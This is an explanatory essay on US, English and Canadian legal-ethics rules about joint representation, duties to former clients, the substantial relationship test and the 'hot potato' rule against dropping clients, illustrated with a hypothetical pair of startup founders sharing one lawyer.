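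The lawyer does not have to write a memorandum, teach the new lawyer the law, or, as Spahn notes, reread a court file to refresh their memory. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers must provide information to former clients, but there are limits* reports two of the opinion's examples. A lawyer who handled the sale of a business must explain, while the transaction is still in progress, why certain terms were left out of the contract. The lawyer does not have to answer a litigator investigating a possible malpractice claim after the deal is done, because that is a different matter.

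If Ana's new lawyer calls while the founders' agreement is still a draft, the old lawyer should therefore explain why it has no vesting clause. If Ana sues Ben two years after signing, Opinion 520 probably does not require an answer. The lawyer must confirm that the former client consents before talking to new counsel. Neither of the opinion's examples involves co-clients, but if Ben's job is still secret, it meets every condition for disclosure except that revealing it would betray his confidence. Rule 1.9(c) protects his confidences as well as Ana's, so Opinion 520 probably does not override a duty to keep his secret.

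Desteian thinks the duty to answer later questions is sensible but has weak legal support. The ABA committee's opinion relies on a 1998 Wisconsin case that applied Rule 1.4, the duty of communication, even though the committee says that this duty ends with the representation. In an earlier opinion, the committee said that Rule 1.16(d) covers only steps taken at termination or soon afterward. Desteian says the committee doesn't explain how that fits with a duty to answer later questions.

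### The cost of withdrawal and the threat of it

Suppose the joint lawyer quotes $8,000 for the founders' agreement, and separate lawyers would have cost $16,000 in total. The lawyer withdraws after earning $6,000. Each founder hires a new lawyer, who reuses some of the drafts and charges $6,000. The founders have paid $18,000, which is $2,000 more than if they had never shared a lawyer and $10,000 more than if they had stayed on good terms. On these figures, sharing a lawyer is cheaper on average if the chance of a split is below 80%.

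Fees are a weak reason to refuse joint representation on a small agreement. Delay can be a bigger problem, since an investor may not wait for two new lawyers to read the file. A split just before trial is much worse, because both new lawyers have to learn the whole case quickly.

The cost also gives each client a way to pressure the other. Ana still has savings, while Ben lives on a small salary and would struggle to find $6,000. If they disagree over his shares, she can threaten to end the joint representation, even without a good reason, and he may accept her terms to avoid the bill.

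If the lawyer learns that Ana is using the prospect of the lawyer's withdrawal to pressure Ben, the conflict is actual even if he gives in, because she is seeking an advantage that the lawyer could not have helped her get. The lawyer has to discuss it with both founders and may have to withdraw.

In a lawsuit, this threat is less effective because the lawyer needs the court's permission to withdraw. In other matters, comment 21 gives some protection. It sometimes lets the lawyer keep the other client, especially if nothing material had changed when the first revoked consent, so Ana would risk losing her lawyer while Ben kept his. The sixth and seventh terms of the founders' letter give up that protection, so Ana's threat would be certain to work. The founders could reduce the problem by setting aside money for two replacement lawyers at the start, while Ben can still negotiate on equal terms.

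## Acting against a former client and the substantial relationship test

Suppose that after the founders' lawyer withdraws, Ana and Ben finish their agreement with new lawyers and start the company. Over the next few years, three people ask the old lawyer to act against Ana. Ben wants to sue her over the division of shares. Her landlord wants to collect unpaid rent on her apartment. An investor who has bought her half of the company wants her to cover a tax bill from its first year.

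Because Ana is now a former client, Model Rule 1.9 restricts the lawyer less than Rule 1.7 would. How much less depends mainly on whether the new case is "substantially related" to the old one, which the D.C. Bar considers one of the most contentious questions a lawyer faces.

### What Rule 1.9 forbids

Paragraph (a), which Colorado Lawyer (2020) quotes in Colorado's version, bars a lawyer from a new case when four things are true:

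1. The lawyer represented someone in an earlier matter, and that representation has ended.
2. The new matter is the same as the earlier one or substantially related to it.
3. The new client's interests are materially adverse to the former client's.
4. The former client has not given informed consent, confirmed in writing.

Lawyers sometimes get the first element wrong because they never told the client the work was over. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 1.9 Duties to Former Clients* recommends sending a disengagement letter promptly. Without one, Ana might reasonably believe she still has a lawyer, and she could then object even to the landlord's case. A firm also cannot drop a client in order to use the looser rule for former clients.

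Rule 1.9 does not define material adversity. The American Bar Association's ethics committee tried to define it in February 2021, in Formal Opinion 497 (Woolf and Newhouse, 2021). Under the opinion, a lawyer acts adversely by suing a former client, negotiating against them, cross-examining them, or attacking work that the lawyer did for them. General economic harm is not enough. If Ana's former lawyer helps a rival software company raise money and Ana's company then loses customers, the lawyer has not acted against her as the committee defines it.

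A lawyer can attack work they did for a former client without opposing that client in court. In an example the law firm Stinson discussed in April 2026, a lawyer had represented a city against a quarry and won a settlement that let the city choose the route of the quarry's trucks. Landowners along the route then asked the same lawyer to sue the quarry over the traffic. The city would not be a party, and the lawyer would again be opposing the quarry. Stinson still found a conflict, because the new suit would undermine what the lawyer had obtained for the city.

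Paragraph (c) protects Ana even in cases that paragraph (a) allows. The lawyer may not reveal what they learned while representing her, or use it to her disadvantage, unless another rule permits it. This duty does not expire. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers' Duty of Confidentiality, Part V* notes that a lawyer may use information that has become "generally known". In 2017 the ABA committee interpreted this narrowly, as information that the public or the client's industry widely recognizes. A fact in a court file does not qualify merely because anyone could look it up.

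### How a client can prove a conflict without revealing secrets

A former client who wants to stop a lawyer from acting against them would have to reveal harmful information to the court, and therefore to the opponent, to prove that the lawyer knows it.

In *T.C. Theatre Corp. v. Warner Bros. Pictures* (1953), Judge Weinfeld, a federal trial judge in New York, decided when a lawyer may act against a former client. Thomas Cooke had helped defend Universal in the *Paramount* case, in which the government accused film distributors of a nationwide conspiracy. He later helped a cinema owner sue Universal and the other distributors for triple damages over the same conspiracy. Cooke said he had learned no secrets, because he had worked on the appeal from the "cold record" and the government had already made Universal's files public.

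Weinfeld disqualified Cooke without deciding whether this was true. A former client only has to show that the two matters are substantially related. The court then assumes that the client confided in the lawyer about them, and it does not ask what the client said because that would expose the secrets the rule protects. The two matters were clearly related here, since Cooke's new complaint relied on the findings against his old client. While working for Universal, he had warned it by letter that the court's decree, if it stood, would help people sue it for triple damages.

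Weinfeld limited the presumption. The other distributors also wanted Cooke removed because he had attended meetings with their lawyers. Weinfeld refused because they had never been Cooke's clients and, he found, the meetings had mostly concerned procedure. He also declined to presume that Cooke had passed Universal's secrets to the cinema's other lawyers.

The presumption can still disqualify a lawyer who learned nothing confidential. This became a serious problem as firms grew and young lawyers changed jobs more often. In *Silver Chrysler Plymouth v. Chrysler Motors* (1975), a car dealer's lawyer had earlier been a junior associate at the large firm that represented Chrysler. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, let him continue. He had done only minor work for Chrysler, such as brief discussions of procedure or research on a point of law, and the court would not presume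 that everyone at a large firm knows all its clients' secrets.

State authorities later took similar positions. The comments in Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct* allow a lawyer who has changed firms to act against the former firm's client unless the lawyer actually knows protected information. New York State Bar Association's *Opinion 638* considered a lawyer who left a firm that was defending a murder case, became district attorney, and then had to prosecute the same case. The committee concluded that the former-client rule gives the same result as a test of whether the lawyer took part personally and substantially.

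The founders' lawyer cannot use this argument because that lawyer personally did all of Ana's work. A colleague at the same firm usually cannot take the case either, because Rule 1.10 generally extends one lawyer's conflict to the whole firm.

### How close the two matters must be

In *Analytica v. NPD Research* (1983), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, made the presumption part of the definition of a substantial relationship. A law firm had received financial information about NPD, a market research company, while arranging for it to transfer shares to a valued employee. After the employee left, the firm represented a competitor connected with him when it brought an antitrust suit against NPD.

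Judge Posner wrote that two matters are substantially related if the lawyer could have obtained confidential information in the first that would be relevant in the second, whether or not the lawyer actually did. The firm could not avoid disqualification by assigning different lawyers, because the firm itself had changed sides. The court thought that NPD had been the firm's client in the share transfer, but would have reached the same result if only the employee had been, because NPD had confided in the firm as a client would.

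Posner's wording is broad because a lawyer "could" learn almost anything from a client. Comment 3 to Rule 1.9, which the ABA added in 2002, instead refers to what the lawyer would "normally" have learned. As the North Carolina State Bar quotes it, the comment treats matters as substantially related if they involve the same transaction or legal dispute, or if there is a substantial risk that information normally obtained in the old matter would materially help the new client.

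Washington Courts' version of the comment gives the example of a lawyer who obtained environmental permits for a shopping center. That lawyer may not represent neighbors who cite environmental concerns to oppose rezoning the land, but may defend a tenant of the finished center whom the owner wants to evict for not paying rent. The permit work and the eviction involve the same building and owner, but a lawyer working on permits would not normally learn anything useful about a tenant's rent.

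Under the same comment, information that has reached the public or the former client's opponents ordinarily does not disqualify the lawyer. Information can also become too old to matter.

General knowledge of how an organization works, which lawyers call the client's "playbook", ordinarily does not count either. Hinshaw's *Ghosts of Clients Past* explains the term. Suppose a lawyer used to defend a hotel chain against injured guests and knows that it usually settles before trial. The lawyer may later represent a guest who slipped in one of its lobbies. A lawyer who had advised the chain about that lobby's floor could not, because knowing specific facts relevant to the new case ordinarily disqualifies a lawyer. If playbook knowledge were enough, a company with many lawsuits could prevent every lawyer it had ever hired from opposing it.

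The line is blurry, since the most that a chain will pay for a broken wrist is both a habit of the chain and a useful fact. The comment's exception also covers only organizations. For a person like Ana, a court would have to decide by analogy whether knowing that she hates conflict and gives in early is general knowledge of her character or confidential information.

### When the former clients shared the lawyer

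The presumption in *T.C. Theatre* makes less sense for co-clients because it is based on the assumption that the former client told the lawyer things the new client doesn't know. Ana and Ben had agreed to have no relevant secrets from each other, so Ben already knows, or was entitled to know, anything useful the lawyer could tell him about the founders' agreement. On this reasoning, the lawyer ought to be free to represent Ben against Ana.

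The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument in a case about the Brennan family, who ran restaurants in New Orleans. From 1971, Edward Wegmann was general counsel to all the family's companies, which shared the cost of his retainer. He helped register the name "Brennan's", the phrase "Breakfast at Brennan's" and a rooster design as service marks in the name of one company. The family then quarrelled and, in November 1974, divided the companies between two groups. They never discussed who would keep the marks. Wegmann continued to represent the group that did not own the registering company, and he defended that group when the registering company sued over the marks in 1976.

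In *Brennan's, Inc. v. Brennan's Restaurants, Inc.*, Tjoflat (1979) explained that Wegmann's clients had confused privilege with the duty of confidentiality. If Wegmann had represented both sides jointly, neither could assert privilege against the other. But a lawyer may not use information from a representation against the client who provided it, even if other people know it. Tjoflat added that clients would feel wronged if an opponent beat them with the help of their former lawyer, and that this would damage public confidence in the courts. The court disqualified Wegmann.

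Tjoflat did not call this a duty of loyalty, but it is hard to explain the decision by information alone. If the earlier representation had been joint, the court would let Arnold Sprung, the trademark lawyer Wegmann had brought in to help, stay on the case, because Wegmann could not have told him anything that their clients did not already know or have a right to know. Sprung could then stay even if he knew everything Wegmann knew, while Wegmann had to leave because the other company had once trusted him as its lawyer.

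The trial court still had to decide whether the representation was joint, since the company claimed that Wegmann had registered the marks for it alone. If the company was right, Sprung would have to leave the case only if he had learned something from Wegmann that the company had meant to keep from the other group.

The Second Circuit had gone the other way in *Allegaert v. Perot* (1977), when it refused to disqualify the law firms of Ross Perot's companies. The bankruptcy trustee of the brokerage Walston argued that the two firms had represented Walston in an earlier shareholder suit, which everyone agreed was substantially similar to the new one. The firms replied that they had been working for their regular clients, although they had sent Walston some of the bills.

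The court did not resolve this or decide whether the matters were substantially related. Under its rule, a court reaches that second question only if the lawyer could have received information that the former client reasonably expected the lawyer to withhold from the present client, and Walston could not reasonably have expected that.

The two decisions are easier to reconcile on their facts than on their reasoning. The Second Circuit affirmed "on the peculiar facts of this case", and Walston had its own general counsel throughout, whereas Wegmann had been general counsel to both sides. But under the Second Circuit's rule as stated, Wegmann might well have been able to remain as counsel, because the company that sued could not have expected him to keep its trademark business from the rest of the family.

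The Model Rules follow *Brennan's*. Under Comment 1 to Rule 1.9, in the Minnesota version published by the state's Revisor of Statutes, a lawyer who has represented several clients in a matter may not later represent one against the others in the same or a substantially related matter unless all the affected clients give informed consent. *Allegaert* is now important mainly as the source of the accommodation-client doctrine. Minkoff considers its analysis outmoded but still influential in New York.

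The best argument for *Allegaert* is that the ban does little for the former client. Ben can repeat to a new lawyer everything Ana said at their meetings, and under *Brennan's* the old lawyer can hand over the joint file. Ben has to pay the new lawyer to read it, but Ana's words can still be used in court. Even so, Ana would not want the lawyer who helped her understand a clause to cross-examine her about what she thought it meant. A co-client who expected that might also be more guarded from the start, and the joint lawyer needs frank answers to draft an agreement that suits both. The expense to Ben therefore seems worth accepting, especially since he knew from the engagement letter that he would need a new lawyer if they split.

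Under California's rule, matters are substantially related if there is a substantial risk that the lawyer would breach one of two duties to the former client, according to the Bar Association of San Francisco's *Duties Owed to Former Clients Under the New Rules of Professional Conduct*. The lawyer must not use the former client's confidential information against them or do anything that would injure them in the matter the lawyer handled for them.

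### *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v KPMG*

English law restricts acting against former clients only to protect their confidential information. In the leading case, the accounting firm KPMG had spent many months helping Prince Jefri, a brother of the Sultan of Brunei, with a private lawsuit, and had learned a great deal about his finances. KPMG also audited the Brunei Investment Agency, which he had chaired. In 1998 the government of Brunei hired KPMG to investigate the agency, which was likely to harm the prince's interests. KPMG tried to keep the investigation team separate from the team that had worked on his lawsuit.

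That December, the House of Lords stopped KPMG from continuing. Lord Millett, who gave the main speech, treated accountants who provide litigation support like solicitors. He held that a firm's duty of loyalty ends when the client's retainer does, and that only the duty to protect confidential information continues. A former client has to show that the firm holds confidential information relevant to the new matter, though a court may infer this readily. The firm then has to show that there is no real risk that the information will reach the people working for the other side. KPMG could not show this, because it had set up its information barriers just for this job, within a single department whose staff were used to working together.

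Prince Jefri would probably have won in the United States too, perhaps more easily. The difference between the English and American rules matters more for former co-clients. Ana would struggle to identify information about the founders' agreement that was confidential from Ben, so Lord Millett's reasoning would give her little basis for stopping the lawyer from acting for him. Wegmann might also have been allowed to defend the Brennan companies in an English court.

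### Ben, the landlord and the investor

Ben's suit over the shares concerns the transaction the lawyer handled for both founders. The lawyer therefore cannot take it without Ana's written consent, even if the lawyer knows nothing that Ben doesn't. *Allegaert* would not help Ben, because Ana had no other lawyer during the joint work. The founders' letter also rules it out, since the lawyer promised never to represent one founder against the other over the company.

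The landlord's claim is adverse to Ana, but whether she paid her rent has nothing to do with how she and Ben divided their company. The lawyer can probably take the case, as in the comment's example of the shopping-center tenant. But while discussing the founders' agreement, Ana told the lawyer that her savings were tied up until March. If the landlord asks whether to accept an offer from her to pay in installments, the lawyer may not use that fact. It may be too old to be useful by the time of the rent dispute. If it is still current, the lawyer should refuse the case, because the landlord is entitled to a lawyer who can advise on the offer freely.

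The investor's claim is the hardest of the three. Suppose the company deducted interest on Ana's $200,000 as if it were a loan, the tax authority decided it was an investment, and the investor blames Ana for how the books recorded it. The sale of her shares and the founding of the company are different transactions, so whether the matters are substantially related depends on what a lawyer drafting a founders' agreement would normally learn. Such a lawyer would ask whether Ana was lending money or buying shares, so the matters probably are substantially related. The age of the information doesn't help the lawyer either, because the dispute is about the company's first year.

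In *Wander v Meier*, a New York appeals court upheld the disqualification of a lawyer who had represented a textile company in two earlier transactions, because the new lawsuit put the company's financial condition at issue.

The answer would probably change if the tax bill concerned payroll returns that the company filed after the lawyer had left. A lawyer who had only drafted the founders' agreement would know nothing about those returns, except perhaps Ben's planned salary, which the returns would show anyway.

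## The hot potato rule against dropping a client

The founders' old lawyer may represent Ana's landlord in a suit against her because she is now a former client. If the landlord had called while the lawyer was still drafting the founders' agreement, Ana could have kept the lawyer from taking the case by refusing consent, even though her rent has nothing to do with the company. As Fucile points out in *The 'Hot Potato' Rule*, a current client may refuse for a good reason, a bad reason or no reason.

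A firm can therefore gain a lot by turning a current client into a former one. Suppose Ana has hired a second, larger firm to negotiate the lease on a studio. Halfway through, a bank asks that firm to sue her for $150,000 on a loan she guaranteed for her brother. The lease will earn the firm $5,000 and the lawsuit perhaps $60,000. Ana won't consent. The firm writes to her that it can no longer represent her and files the bank's case the following week. The lease and the loan are unrelated unless the landlord asked for her financial statements, which would have given the firm information the bank could use.

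If the letter made Ana a former client, the firm could end her veto whenever someone offered it a better case. Under the hot potato rule, a court disregards the letter. It treats Ana as a current client under Rule 1.7, finds that she did not consent, and can remove the firm from the bank's case. Most of the argument about the rule arises because judges developed it and the text of the Model Rules does not mention it.

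### *Jelco* and *Picker*

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, stated the idea in *Unified Sewerage Agency v. Jelco* (1981). According to a 1982 case comment, *Dual Representation in Unrelated Matters Permitted with Client Consent*, the Portland firm Kobin & Meyer had been general counsel to a concrete subcontractor for more than ten years when Jelco, the prime contractor on the same project, asked the firm to represent it against the electrical subcontractor. The firm warned Jelco repeatedly that it would side with the concrete company in any dispute between them. Jelco hired the firm anyway, and kept it even after being sued by the concrete company. Months later, Jelco fired the firm and asked the court to remove it from the concrete company's case.

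The court said in a footnote that Jelco still counted as a current client, because otherwise a lawyer "could always convert a present client into a 'former client'" by choosing when to stop work. This was the first appearance of the idea, although Jelco itself had ended the relationship. The court still allowed the firm to stay in the case, because Jelco had knowingly consented to the conflict and the court thought the firm could represent both companies adequately in unrelated matters.

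The name comes from a patent case six years later. Jones Day was suing Varian Associates on behalf of Picker International, a client it had represented in more than a hundred patent cases, according to the New Hampshire Bar Association's *Material Adverse Effect Under Rule 1.16(b)(1)*. During the suit, Jones Day merged with McDougall, Hersh & Scott, Varian's longtime law firm. The firms asked their clients to let the merged firm keep representing Picker and promised elaborate screening to protect Varian's confidences. Varian refused, and three weeks later McDougall Hersh withdrew from representing it.

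In *Picker Intern., Inc. v. Varian Associates, Inc.*, Judge Aldrich (1987) disqualified the merged firm, writing that "a firm may not drop a client like a hot potato," especially to keep a far more lucrative client happy. She thought the firm's only legitimate choice was to withdraw from Picker's case. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, affirmed in 1989 in an opinion by Judge Michel that covered two of Picker's patent suits.

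### *Premera* and *Markham*

A firm can break the rule through carelessness. In *Atlantic Specialty Insurance v. Premera Blue Cross* (2016), which Fucile recounts, a partner in a firm's Portland office took a case for one subsidiary of a large insurance group. He entered only that subsidiary in the firm's conflict-checking system, and he did not add the other companies even after the insurer sent him guidelines explaining that a lawyer who represented any part of the group represented all of it. Later the Seattle office sued another subsidiary on behalf of a longstanding client. When the insurer objected, the firm withdrew from the Portland case and argued that the two matters were unrelated. The federal court in Seattle disqualified the firm.

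Greenberg Traurig tried to avoid opposing a current client by withdrawing first in *Markham Concepts v. Hasbro*, a dispute over *The Game of Life* that a Rhode Island federal court decided in July 2016. The firm had worked for Hasbro since 2008, including on patent applications. In 2016 it wanted to hire two lawyers who were suing Hasbro for Markham, so it asked Hasbro for a waiver. Hasbro refused, and the firm dropped Hasbro, hired the two lawyers and took over Markham's case.

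According to Midpage's summary, the court applied the hot potato rule but weighed the harm to each side instead of treating disqualification as automatic. Markham would lose its lead lawyers, but it had others on record and the case was at an early stage. Hasbro did not have to show that its confidences were at risk, because a deliberate breach of loyalty was enough. The court disqualified the firm and both lawyers.

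The judge added in a footnote, which the New Hampshire Bar Association quotes, that lawyers may still stop representing clients. Greenberg Traurig could have wound down its work for Hasbro and declined new matters, but it was wrong to drop Hasbro solely to act against it.

A test based on motive can be hardest on firms that were open with their clients. The evidence against Greenberg Traurig was mainly that it asked for consent, was refused, and then withdrew. A firm that never asked would leave less evidence. Still, few firms will be able to give another reason for dropping a client just before suing it.

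### Conflicts the firm did not cause

Courts relax the rule when the firm did not cause the conflict. Fucile describes two common exceptions. One, the "thrust upon" exception, covers the unforeseeable conflicts in Comment 5 to Rule 1.7, such as when a client buys a company that the firm is suing.

The D.C. Bar applied similar reasoning in Opinion 272 (1997), which the George Mason American Inn of Court's *Legal Ethics Update* (2025) reprints. A firm had long advised Client A on matters before a government agency and did occasional contract work for Client B. B hired other lawyers to bring a case against A before the agency, and then refused to let the firm defend A. The firm had done nothing for B in months, but the committee assumed that B was still a client, partly because B seemed to think so.

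The committee let the firm drop B and defend A. It followed a 1991 Alabama decision, *AmSouth Bank v. Drummond*, in which the court had considered four things:

- who had created the conflict
- how much the remaining client would lose if the firm left
- whether the firm withdrew promptly after failing to get consent
- how little the dropped client would lose

The committee then considered the opposite case, in which a stranger asks the firm to sue an existing client. It thought the firm could not drop the client to take the case. The stranger might have picked the firm because of what the firm knew about that client, and would lose little by hiring another, while the client would almost certainly suffer some disruption or expense. Ana's position is close to that example, since the bank had no earlier claim on the firm's loyalty and the firm could have turned it down.

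Law firm mergers ordinarily fall outside the exception, and *Picker* arose from one. A firm has no say when its client buys another company, but it chooses its own merger partner and can compare client lists before signing. The result is hard on the client who loses a lawyer, since Picker, like the dropped client, had done nothing wrong and had relied on Jones Day for years. But if a firm could use a merger to escape a conflict, it could expand by dropping whichever client paid less.

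The other exception, "mere happenstance", usually covers a firm that appears in court without realizing that the opponent is its client and withdraws quickly when it finds out. Fucile considers these decisions unclear, but they usually depend on whether the firm was at fault and whether the client suffered harm. The Portland partner in *Premera* could hardly have used the exception after ignoring the insurer's guidelines.

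Some courts also decline to apply the rule when the dropped client used the firm only occasionally. In 2009, an Illinois federal court described such work as "sporadic, non-litigious and unrelated" to the new case. John Leubsdorf, a law professor who studied the decisions in 2011, found that judges often used their discretion to deny disqualification, leaving the doctrine unenforced. He also discussed different outcomes where the client had fired the lawyer first or was only an accommodation client.

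### Formal Opinion 516

The ABA's ethics committee addressed the rule in Formal Opinion 516, issued on April 2, 2025. The opinion interprets Rule 1.16(b)(1), which lets a lawyer withdraw without any particular reason if this has no "material adverse effect on the interests of the client". The majority defined that effect as a significant setback to the progress of the client's matter, a significant increase in its cost, or significant harm to the client's chance of achieving its objectives. Only harm in the matter the lawyer is handling counts, not the client's disappointment or feeling of betrayal.

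A lawyer can also repair the harm. Suppose the firm has done $3,000 of the $5,000 of work on Ana's lease. A new lawyer charges $2,000 to read the file and $2,000 to finish, so Ana pays $7,000 in all. If the firm refunds $2,000 and the landlord is in no hurry, she gets the lease she wanted for the legal fee she expected. On the majority's reading, the firm may then withdraw and earn $60,000 by suing her.

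The majority based this result on the rule's text and history. Other parts of Rule 1.16(b) list reasons for withdrawing, such as a client's fraud, but paragraph (b)(1) lists none, so the lawyer's motive is irrelevant. The ABA's earlier code had no such provision and required either good cause or the client's consent. Judge Aldrich decided *Picker* under a code like that earlier one.

The majority also argued that the Model Rules generally forbid disloyalty because it is likely to make the lawyer's work worse, and that this concern ends once the lawyer has properly withdrawn. The hot potato rule comes from the common law duty of loyalty and from courts' concern for public confidence in lawyers. Judges may disqualify a firm to punish disloyalty or to remove the incentive for it, even if the lawyer has not broken a conduct rule.

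This position was not new. The D.C. committee had quoted the warning in Geoffrey Hazard and William Hodes's legal ethics treatise that an unlimited duty not to drop clients would mean "perpetual servitude". Kelln's student note *Dropping the Hot Potato*, which argues for abolishing the rule, also cites a 1996 ABA opinion about lawyers who want to discuss a job with the opposing firm in a case. The opinion allows such a lawyer to withdraw before those discussions, without the client's consent, if this does not harm the client, even though the lawyer's reason for leaving is also self-interested.

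The ABA Journal's *When are lawyers barred from dropping clients because of 'materially adverse' effect* reported that two of the committee's ten members dissented. Brian Faughnan and Wendy Muchman objected that the majority never directly answered whether firing a client in order to sue it could itself be a material adverse effect. They feared that lawyers would underestimate how many courts apply the hot potato rule. They also thought the majority should have covered business deals, and firms that discover too late that they have accepted a case against a client. Rule 1.16(a) requires such a firm to drop at least one of the two clients. The dissenters also wanted the committee to urge lawyers to close the files of clients whose work is finished.

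The majority implicitly answered the dissenters' main question, because a suit over a loan guarantee does no harm in the matter of a lease. But its answer depends on reading "the interests of the client" to mean only the client's interests in the lease matter, and the words are not so limited. The D.C. committee had read its own version of the rule more broadly in 1997, writing that a client whose lawyer leaves to bring a lucrative suit against it would suffer material harm "virtually by definition".

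### Did the majority settle anything?

The hot potato rule concerns when a client becomes a former client under the conflict rules, which Rule 1.16 leaves open because it covers only when a lawyer may withdraw. A court could agree that the firm was entitled to stop work on Ana's lease and still hold it to Rule 1.7 in the bank's case. The *Markham* court came close to this. It accepted that Greenberg Traurig might have ended the relationship for other reasons, but held that dropping Hasbro to take a conflicting case breached Rule 1.7. That holding is hard to reconcile with the majority's view that the doctrine lies outside the conduct rules.

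The opinion also does not help a firm that accepts the new case first. If the larger firm starts advising the bank about suing Ana while still negotiating her lease, it already has a conflict under Rule 1.7, and withdrawing does not undo it. Even serious talks with the bank could give the firm a personal interest in finishing her lease quickly or finding reasons to withdraw. Fucile notes that when lawyers face discipline in these situations, it is for the conflict and not the withdrawal, and cites a Montana lawyer disciplined under Rule 1.7 in 2004.

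In a 2019 article, William Barker compared the doctrine with the Model Rules and concluded that they lead to the same result in most circumstances. He relied on a comment to Rule 1.3, under which a lawyer should generally finish agreed work, and on the ban on harmful withdrawals. His argument is persuasive for a client in the middle of a lawsuit or a deal, where changing lawyers nearly always does some harm. It is weaker for Ana's lease if the firm pays for the duplicated work, and weaker still for a client whose last matter with the firm ended months ago.

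Commentators are similarly divided. *ABA passes the hot potato in recent ethics opinion* (Law for Lawyers Today, 2025) accepts that a firm may still face disqualification, but asks on what basis if the withdrawal did no harm, the matters are unrelated and the firm uses no confidential information. Boleman's *Attorneys weigh in on ABA 'hot potato' doctrine opinion* (2025) reports the reactions of three Virginia lawyers. Jeffrey Geiger thought that a client would probably regard being dropped and sued as significant harm. Jim McCauley, formerly the state bar's ethics counsel, worried that nearly every withdrawal costs the client something, so "significant" expense gives lawyers little guidance. Jim Gibson, a law professor, expected the permission to apply only in very limited circumstances.

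In a July 2025 column, Wernz offers a textual argument for the majority. The last item in Rule 1.16(b) lets a lawyer withdraw for "other good cause", and the word "other" implies that everything earlier in the list, including harmless withdrawal, is also good cause. He thinks this should protect a lawyer from discipline, but that its effect on disqualification remains to be seen. He also proposes a "cold potato corollary", under which a firm with no unfinished work for a client may end the relationship in order to sue that client. This seems right, because the client loses only the expectation of future work. A prompt disengagement letter also ends the relationship, with less room for argument.

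The opinion's practical effect will vary by state. California's Rule 1.16 lacks the provision that the committee interpreted (Moses, 2025, *ABA Formal Opinion 516 Provides Clarity Regarding Permissive Withdrawal From Attorney-Client Relationship*). The New Hampshire Bar Association expects its state's highest court to look closely at the text of Rule 1.16(b)(1), although that court disqualified a firm in 2021 without finding that the firm had broken any rule. The American Bar Association's committee has kept its test and restated it in Formal Opinion 523.

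The majority probably has the better reading of Rule 1.16, but courts have good reason to keep the hot potato rule. Without it, a firm could get around a client's refusal to consent in an unrelated matter by dropping that client when a better offer came along, and the refund to Ana shows how little the firm might have to pay for doing so. Disqualification takes away the $60,000, whereas a duty to repair the harm to her lease would let the firm keep it.

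### *McKercher*

The Supreme Court of Canada addressed the same problem in *Canadian National Railway v. McKercher* (2013). McKercher, a Saskatchewan law firm, was acting for the railway, CN, on several matters when it agreed to bring a $1.75 billion class action alleging that CN had overcharged farmers for moving grain. McKercher did not tell CN beforehand, and CN learned of the suit when it received the claim. The firm quickly dropped most of its other work for CN.

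Chief Justice McLachlin, writing for a unanimous court, found three breaches of duty. Canadian lawyers may not act directly against the immediate legal interests of a current client without consent, even in an unrelated matter. Their duty of commitment bars them from summarily dropping a client to avoid this rule. Their duty of candor generally requires them to tell an existing client before accepting a case against it. If the new client won't allow the disclosure, the lawyer must decline the case.

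In the ABA majority's view in Opinion 516, dropping Ana may break no rule of conduct, though a judge may still disqualify the firm. The Canadian court in *McKercher* held that dropping a client this way breaches the lawyer's duty, but that a judge may decide against disqualification. Its reasons for leniency included delay by the client who complains, serious prejudice to the new client, and a firm's reasonable belief that the ban did not apply. The court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether to disqualify the McKercher firm.

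The Canadian veto is also narrower. A client cannot invoke the ban for tactical reasons, or where it would be unreasonable to expect the firm to refuse unrelated cases against that client, as it might be with a government that hires many firms. These exceptions limit which clients can object, so a firm has less need to drop anyone, and they address part of the complaint about perpetual servitude more directly than Opinion 516 does.

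### What the rule adds for co-clients

The hot potato rule adds little when co-clients quarrel over their joint work. If the founders' lawyer drops Ben and sues him on Ana's behalf over the shares, it makes no difference whether Ben is a current or a former client, because Rule 1.9 protects former clients in the same matter. The majority in Opinion 516 gave a similar example, in which a lawyer drafts a prenuptial agreement for one spouse and then wants to help the other litigate what it means.

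It matters when the new case has nothing to do with the joint work. Suppose the bank takes its claim against Ana to the founders' lawyer while the agreement is still a draft. Without her consent, the lawyer cannot drop her and finish the agreement for Ben alone, so dropping her means dropping him too. The lawyer must therefore consider the harm to both. On the earlier figures, a split would leave the founders paying $18,000 for an agreement that should have cost $8,000. Even if the lawyer returned the $6,000 already earned, the founders would be $4,000 worse off. The withdrawal would probably fail the majority's own test unless the lawyer also paid them that $4,000.

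A lawyer can also use a quarrel between the founders as an excuse to drop Ana and take the bank's case. If the founders fall out over Ben's job and the lawyer has to withdraw, Ana becomes a former client, and the lawyer may later take the bank's case. But the lawyer decides whether a disagreement is serious enough to end the joint representation, and that is partly a matter of judgment. If the bank called on Monday and the lawyer decided on Wednesday that the founders could no longer share counsel, Ana has reason to suspect that the quarrel was an excuse. The lawyer should refuse to discuss the bank's claim until the joint work is over and keep a dated record of what the founders disagreed about.

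The rule also protects a co-client who has other business with the firm. Suppose the founders' lawyer is separately handling Ben's purchase of a house, and Ana, the firm's better client, wants to sue Ben over a car he sold her. Rule 1.9 would let the firm drop the house purchase and take her case, as long as the firm had learned nothing relevant from Ben. The seventh term of the founders' letter covers only disputes over the company, so it would not stop the firm either. Under the hot potato rule, a court could still treat Ben as a current client and remove the firm from the case.

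## Disqualification motions and other penalties for conflicts

Suppose the founders' former lawyer ignores the promise in the engagement letter and sues Ana on Ben's behalf over the division of shares. This breaks Rule 1.9, but Ben's case will usually go ahead until somebody objects. Ana's quickest remedy is a motion to disqualify the lawyer. She can also ask for her fees back, sue the lawyer for damages, or complain to the state's disciplinary authority.

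### Who may bring the motion

The conduct rules determine whether a lawyer has a conflict, but judges developed the procedure for raising it in court. According to *Federal Court in Seattle Addresses Standing for Disqualification Motions*, on the Washington State Bar Association's blog NWSidebar, the moving party must generally be a current or former client of the lawyer and must prove that relationship.

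In *Shenzhen Yihong v. Dbest Products*, decided on August 6, 2026, the defendant in a patent case tried to disqualify lawyers who had brought earlier cases against it. The lawyers knew much about the defendant's business because it had given them documents and negotiated settlements with them during those cases. The court denied the motion because the lawyers had never represented the defendant, and what a lawyer learns about an opponent through litigation does not give the opponent standing to disqualify the lawyer.

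Ana has standing to seek disqualification because she is a former client. If the founders' old employer sued them both and noticed that they shared a lawyer, the employer would normally have no standing. This makes sense because the conflict rules protect the founders, and the employer would gain from leaving them without a lawyer.

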